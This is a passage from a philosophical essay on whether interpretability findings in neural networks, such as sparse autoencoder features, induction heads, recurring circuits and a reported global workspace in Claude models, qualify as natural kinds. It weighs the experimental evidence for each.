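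Whether a network's parts form natural kinds is a separate question from whether the network learns about natural kinds in the outside world. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) discusses the second question. Freiesleben argues that if networks trained on prediction tasks developed the same concepts as people, this would suggest that people also acquire concepts by solving such tasks, rather than through an innate ability to find kinds, as Quine thought. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. They may also rely on shortcuts, such as telling huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. But even if a network had a perfect concept of gold, its direction for gold might have nothing in common with those in other networks except what they represent.

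### Tests for a candidate kind

The four accounts and Craver's argument suggest some practical tests for whether a class is a natural kind. The result may depend on what researchers want to explain and how closely two cases must match to count as the same, so researchers should state both before applying the tests. A class may also pass to a greater or lesser degree.

1. The properties cluster. Members share several properties besides those used to define the class. Dirt fails this test, and so do the billionaire's widgets.
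2. Something explains the clustering, such as a mechanism, a common cause or a shared pressure during training. It must not be that researchers selected only the cases in which the properties occur together. Slater would not require this test, but passing it gives us a better idea of where the cluster will hold.
3. The cluster recurs in independent cases. Further copies of the same network don't count.
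4. The class licenses new predictions that come true. These should concern cases or properties that nobody has examined, and they should be likely to fail if the class is not a kind. Even this test can't expose the claim that all emeralds are grue before 2030.

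## Whether features, attention heads and circuits are natural kinds

Some of interpretability researchers' boldest claims are about natural kinds, though they seldom use the phrase. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form in different models. Their best example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curves at a particular angle, which they found in several image classifiers. They suggested that researchers might one day compile a periodic table of visual features.

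The periodic table sets a high standard for natural kinds. If features meet it, a researcher who learns that a neuron is a curve detector should be able to infer things she did not use to identify it, such as which earlier features feed into it and whether the next network she studies will have a curve detector too.

### Three definitions of a feature

It is surprisingly hard to say what a feature is. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three definitions:

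1. A feature is any function of the input. This lets in too much. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, but "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. Quine's attempt to define similarity failed for much the same reason, because he couldn't let every set of objects count as a property.
2. A feature is a property of the input that people can understand. This leaves out too much. AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, may rely on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet.
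3. A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron.

They wrote the paper with the third definition in mind, although they call it "slightly circular" and say they aren't overly attached to it. The circularity matters to whether features are natural kinds, because if a property must recur across large networks to count as a feature, then features recur across networks by definition. Experiments can still test whether many properties meet the definition, and whether the ones researchers have already labelled do.

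Whether features qualify as natural kinds may depend heavily on the training data. "Toy Models of Superposition" describes an experiment in which a tiny network had to store five properties of differing importance in only two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network gave one dimension each to the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. So the same property may get its own dimension, share one or not be stored at all, depending on how common and how important it is.

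Researchers can discover that a feature recurs across networks only if they define it by something other than recurrence, such as what activates a direction and how that direction affects later layers. They can then look for the feature in other networks and might not find it.

### Splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders let researchers test recurrence on a large scale, because they produce thousands of candidate features at a time. The features change when researchers train an autoencoder with a larger dictionary, meaning one that can learn more features. If features were like chemical elements, the larger dictionary should contain everything in the smaller one and add rarer features.

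Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described one such change, feature splitting, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). A small dictionary had a single entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary for the same model had three entries that divided the base64 text between them. Splitting is no objection to calling features natural kinds, because silver also has different isotopes, and chemists have uses for both the element and its isotopes.

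Feature absorption is more damaging. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports entries that seem to mean "this word starts with S" but do not activate for certain words starting with S, such as "short". A separate entry for "short" encodes the first letter instead.

The training objective explains why this happens. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "is the word *short*" by a direction w, where s and w are perpendicular and have length 1. On the word "short", the activation is s + w. Two dictionaries can both reproduce it exactly:

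| Dictionary entries | Entries active on "short" | Sum of their activations |
|---|---|---|
| s and w | 2 | 2 |
| s and (s + w)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Training rewards sparse descriptions, so it favours the dictionary in the second row. That dictionary describes other words equally well, since w never occurs without s. But its entry for s no longer responds to "short", although the network represents the letter there.

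The resulting entry responds to roughly "words that start with S, except those that have their own entry". This resembles Goodman's "grue", because a researcher might check the entry on a hundred S-words, find that it responds to all of them, and wrongly expect it to respond to the next one. The exceptions also depend on the size of the dictionary she trained, so they partly reflect her instrument.

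Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of a correct dictionary directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others were variants of entries it already had. The team then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary and found that many were combinations of simpler ones. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

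The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the entries of the larger ones can be broken down further. This is strong evidence against dictionary entries being the fundamental units of a network. It is weaker evidence against their being natural kinds, because a natural kind can have parts, as silver atoms do. The second autoencoder, like the first, is also trained to favour sparse descriptions, so the network may not use its decomposition of "Einstein".

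### Dictionaries from different starting points

Even at a fixed size, a dictionary's entries depend on the random seed that sets the autoencoder's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

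In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match. Two features matched if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, a generous standard that allows directions to be up to about 46 degrees apart.

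On average, an entry had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The team called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The remaining 38% of entries fell in between.

| | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
| Share of tokens that activate an average entry | 0.44% | 0.18% |
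| Automatic descriptions that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Automatic descriptions that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The unstable entries also contributed less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to make up for the unstable entries' lower activity, and still found that removing them damaged the predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

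The unstable entries in one dictionary still occupied roughly the same region of activation space as those in another, so they were not simply noise. This region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable entries filled. The autoencoders seem to have found the same region each time but learned different directions within it.

Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen by making artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. A dictionary entry for one of the other 20 reappeared under another seed only about a quarter of the time, even though the position of the plane was fairly consistent across dictionaries.

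### What an unstable instrument can show

One reply to all these results is that they may reflect a bad instrument rather than an absence of real features. The artificial data support this reply, since the 20 features in the plane were real by construction and the autoencoders still failed to agree on them. Absorption also supports it, because the objective can favour the wrong dictionary even when the right one exists.

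Some of the instability comes from the autoencoder itself. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an older type that penalises total activation instead of fixing the number of active entries had almost no unstable entries, but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main type at similar sparsity. Longer training reduced the instability only up to a point, and about 8% of entries were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

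But if the dictionaries are too unreliable to count as evidence against natural kinds, they are also too unreliable to count as evidence for them, at least where they disagree. Someone who attributes every failure to the autoencoder and every success to the network is in the same position as Duhem's particle theorists. She needs a different instrument, or a network whose features she already knows, to work out which failures are due to the method.

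Another possibility is that the natural kinds are regions rather than directions. A circle of weekdays, for instance, lies in a plane, and no pair of axes for that plane is better than any other. On this view, an autoencoder that finds the plane and splits it arbitrarily has found something real but divided it in the wrong way. Gerasimov and colleagues say that basis ambiguity is one mechanism that can produce instability, but they don't claim it explains every unstable feature.

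The half of the dictionary that is stable across seeds looks more promising. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the entries still got good automatic descriptions, but the share of stable entries fell sharply. Stability across seeds is thus decent evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

This result provides little evidence about other networks, because the team trained all 96 autoencoders on the same activations from the same GPT-2 model, in the same order.

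### The induction head

Induction heads are much better candidates for a natural kind than attention heads in general, because they share several properties that nobody designed.

Psychologists have a useful way of assessing such a case. They can't compare a test of anxiety with anxiety itself, so in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed justifying a theoretical term by the network of laws that connect it to other terms and to observations. If anxiety rises before exams, falls with certain drugs and impairs certain tasks, and scores on a questionnaire follow the same pattern, we have reason to think that "anxiety" names something and that the questionnaire measures it. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be at fault, which is Duhem's problem again.

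The network around induction heads has at least four connections.

| Connected property | Evidence for the connection | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the token it attends to | Heads that match prefixes also tend to raise that token's score | Many heads copy a little, so copying doesn't mark off a special class |
| Input from an earlier head | The weights of small models, and a change of architecture | Researchers seldom verify it in large models |
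| Sudden appearance in training | A short window early in training, in models of many sizes | Other things may change in the same window |
| Learning from context | Ablation in small models | The connection often weakens or breaks in larger ones |

The change of architecture is one of the best experiments in the field. In the two-step mechanism, an earlier head has to copy information about the previous token into each position. One-layer transformers have no earlier head, and they normally form no induction heads. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention heads so that each could also draw on the previous token's key, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. If the account is right, a one-layer model with this change should be able to perform induction. It did, and it showed the sudden improvement in learning from context that had previously required two layers. In deeper models, the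 same change made the improvement come earlier in training. Someone who thought of induction heads only as an attention pattern would have had no reason to predict these results.

Olsson and colleagues also found that, in ordinary models with at least two layers, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, while the models' use of context improved abruptly. The cluster extends beyond attention. In *Towards Universality*, Junxuan Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) describe an analogous induction circuit in Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. If this circuit belongs to the same kind as induction heads, then the kind is the induction mechanism, and the head is the form it takes in transformers.

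The connection to in-context learning is the weakest. Sabry and Belz strengthened induction heads without consistently improving learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples illustrates. Across twelve language models, they found that learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models.

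They also found that many function vector heads started out as induction heads and changed during training. A tadpole becomes a frog without changing species, so this need not count against induction heads as a kind. But whether a head belongs to the kind then depends on when in training someone examines it. A researcher who examines only the finished model may miss the connection between the two types of head.

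In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the sensible response is to keep the induction head as a construct and revise the network of laws around it. Induction heads match the current token to an earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed it. They form early in training and, in the models researchers have checked, get their information from an earlier layer. These properties support inferences from one model to another. The claim that made induction heads famous, that they are responsible for in-context learning, supports far fewer.

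### The same algorithm in different heads

A circuit found in one model may recur in another with the same arrangement of parts, or the other model may carry out the same algorithm with different parts. There is better evidence for the second kind of recurrence.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several circuits, including one for indirect object identification, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Heads of the same types appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes lost their role and others took it over, but the overall algorithm remained.

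In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found the name circuit again in GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. About 78% of the heads were the same. The model did poorly on the colour task, apparently because the heads that should have suppressed the wrong answers weren't doing so. When the team made four heads behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

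A natural kind should make this sort of success possible. The researchers used what they knew about how heads of one type work on names to correct errors about colours. This is more impressive than another match between two circuit diagrams, because the intervention could easily have had no effect.

Hu and colleagues take such cases as a reason to reconsider the unit of explanation. Classifying individual heads may capture details of one implementation, while the stable pattern is in the algorithm. Biologists often classify by role in this way. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately and are wired differently, but both form images with a lens, and this alone lets us infer a good deal about what each can see.

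Classifying by role also makes recurrence easier to find, so the roles shouldn't be described too loosely. Under a loose enough description, every network that solves the name task "finds the name that was not repeated". The description has to exclude some networks that get the right answers. The Clock algorithm does this for modular addition, since a Pizza network gets the right answers without using it. A claim that the name algorithm recurs likewise needs a different algorithm that would also solve the name task.

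Some of the apparent turnover among heads could also be measurement error. Méloux and colleagues found that automated searches often return different circuits when researchers resample the prompts, so a head may seem to leave a circuit when only the prompts have changed. The Pythia models are also not very independent of one another, because their developers trained them all on the same text in the same order.

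### Why networks resemble one another

Claims that models resemble each other vary widely in strength. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared neuron activity over 100 million tokens in GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds, looking for neurons that were active on the same inputs in every model. Only 1% to 5% of neurons qualified, although most of these had a clear interpretation. The figure may be low because the networks differ, or because single neurons are poor units for comparing them.

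Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the much more sweeping claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. They compared each item's nearest neighbours, the items represented most similarly to it, in language and vision models, and found more overlap for larger language models. The highest overlap was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether this was strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

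Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, reports that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the items and measuring how much similarity remains by chance. Most of the apparent convergence on measures of overall geometry disappeared after this correction. The networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

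*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture. People had bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing pictures they liked. The team trained others to draw the same pictures using gradient descent, the usual method. The pictures were nearly identical, but the networks' internals were very different. In the bred networks, a single weight could control something recognisable, such as whether a skull's mouth was open. The trained networks weren't organised this way. These networks are very different from language models, but they show that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee similar internals.

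Where networks do resemble one another, the usual explanation is that they learned from similar data with similar objectives. This similar training could be Boyd's causal mechanism, which holds the cluster together, but it could also be a reason to discount the resemblance. Suppose, for illustration, that a network has a 30% chance of learning some feature. If ten networks learn independently, all ten will have the feature about six times in a million. If the text they share determines whether they all learn it, all ten will have it 30% of the time. Finding the feature in all ten is therefore remarkable if they learned independently, but almost worthless as evidence if the shared text determined the result.

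Which view is right depends on the inference. Shared training justifies a prediction about whether the next transformer trained on web text will have induction heads, just as a shared environment helps justify predictions about a species. The earlier cases don't need to be independent of that training. But shared training is a confounder if the conclusion is that any system that learns language must have induction heads, or that a feature reflects the structure of reality, and studying more models of the same sort will hardly help.

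Researchers can find out how far a cluster extends by changing one of the shared causes at a time. Sabry and Belz changed the training text, and Zhong and colleagues changed the attention mechanism. Each experiment provides more evidence about the boundaries of a kind than testing another dozen models built and trained the same way.

### A global workspace in a language model

The most ambitious recent claim of this type compares language models with brains. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors working mostly in isolation, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace they can all read. We can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language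 Models*, report that Anthropic's Claude models have developed something similar, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

They began with one property, whether the model is ready to put a representation into words. To find such representations, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at the same position and later ones:

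J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over positions t and t′ ≥ t in 1,000 prompts

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at some point. The team calls combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. They then tested, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the J-space has the functions of a workspace.

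| Function | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of a sport; the team swaps "soccer" for "rugby" | It reports rugby |
| Control | The model copies a sentence while thinking of citrus fruits | The direction for "orange" becomes active |
| Reasoning | Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has; the team swaps "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Flexible use | The team makes the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about different facts | The answers fit the new item in 76 of 192 trials |
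| Selectivity | The model reads a Spanish passage; the team swaps "Spanish" for "French" | It calls the passage French but continues it in Spanish |

The swap for reasoning succeeded on 70% of 50 similar questions. The swap for flexible use succeeded in 101 trials at double strength, and failures clustered where the original item had been only weakly active.

In an especially good control, the team used a method that didn't involve the J-space to find the representation of an unspoken intermediate step, such as the spider, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part carried only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the team also held the relevant J-space directions at their original values. So the same information affects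 the answer more inside the J-space than outside it.

By the standard of clustering, this is a good start. The search selected for readiness for report, so the J-space's success at changing reports is no surprise, but the search did not select for its role in reasoning or its lack of any role in continuing Spanish text. The structural evidence is more mixed. The J-space behaves like a workspace only in the middle layers, accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and has unusually broad connections with other components. Some of this breadth may come from the method, which picks directions by their average effect on everything the model might later produce.

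The J-space would need to share more with the brain's workspace to belong to the same kind. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the workspace theory, list several differences in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), written at Anthropic's invitation. The brain's workspace depends on loops that sustain activity, while a transformer's layers run once in order for each token. The theory predicts specialised neurons with long connections, but the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. Human working memory holds perhaps three or four items, while the J-space has about 25 active directions, although these may amount to only around six distinct ideas. Half of the original theory concerns separate, specialised processors outside the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues add that they have no evidence of these outside the J-space.

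These differences probably rule out a single kind if every member must have the same underlying mechanism, but they may not matter if the kind is defined by role, as eyes are. Dehaene and Naccache regard such details as largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously, because they view conscious processing as a function. This is Craver's problem of how much detail two mechanisms must share, and no measurement of Claude will settle it.

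A better question is whether we can use knowledge of one workspace to predict anything about the other. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly, so a faint image either becomes conscious or doesn't. Neuroscientists call this transition ignition. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache noted that the paper had not shown ignition in Claude and suggested experiments. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From about the layer where the workspace begins, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

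The prediction was made before the result, which counts in its favor. But the test isn't very severe, because the whole activation switched sharply, not only the part in the J-space. A network that has to select one country before answering might switch sharply even without a workspace. Two other predictions have had partial success. The model was moderately worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind, as expected if it has a workspace with limited capacity. In another test, where the first word of a sequence determined the last, preliminary results suggest that ablating the J-space hurts the model's predictions when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent. People similarly seem to need conscious access to link two events across a gap.

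The evidence also comes from few independent cases, and most of it concerns models from one developer, though the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mentions that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems in general converge on this organisation under the right computational pressures, but the only examples are brains and language models. The models learned from text that people wrote, much of it about what people think, notice and intend. They may have reached a similar solution because it is a good one, or because they learned to imitate people, who already had it.

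Gurnee and colleagues make a prediction that would help separate these explanations. They suspect that the J-space consists of words because the model can only produce words, so a model that also generates images might develop a visual part to its workspace. A network trained on something other than human language, such as protein sequences, would be a stronger test. If it also developed a small set of representations that many later processes share and that only its harder tasks require, imitation would be a poor explanation.
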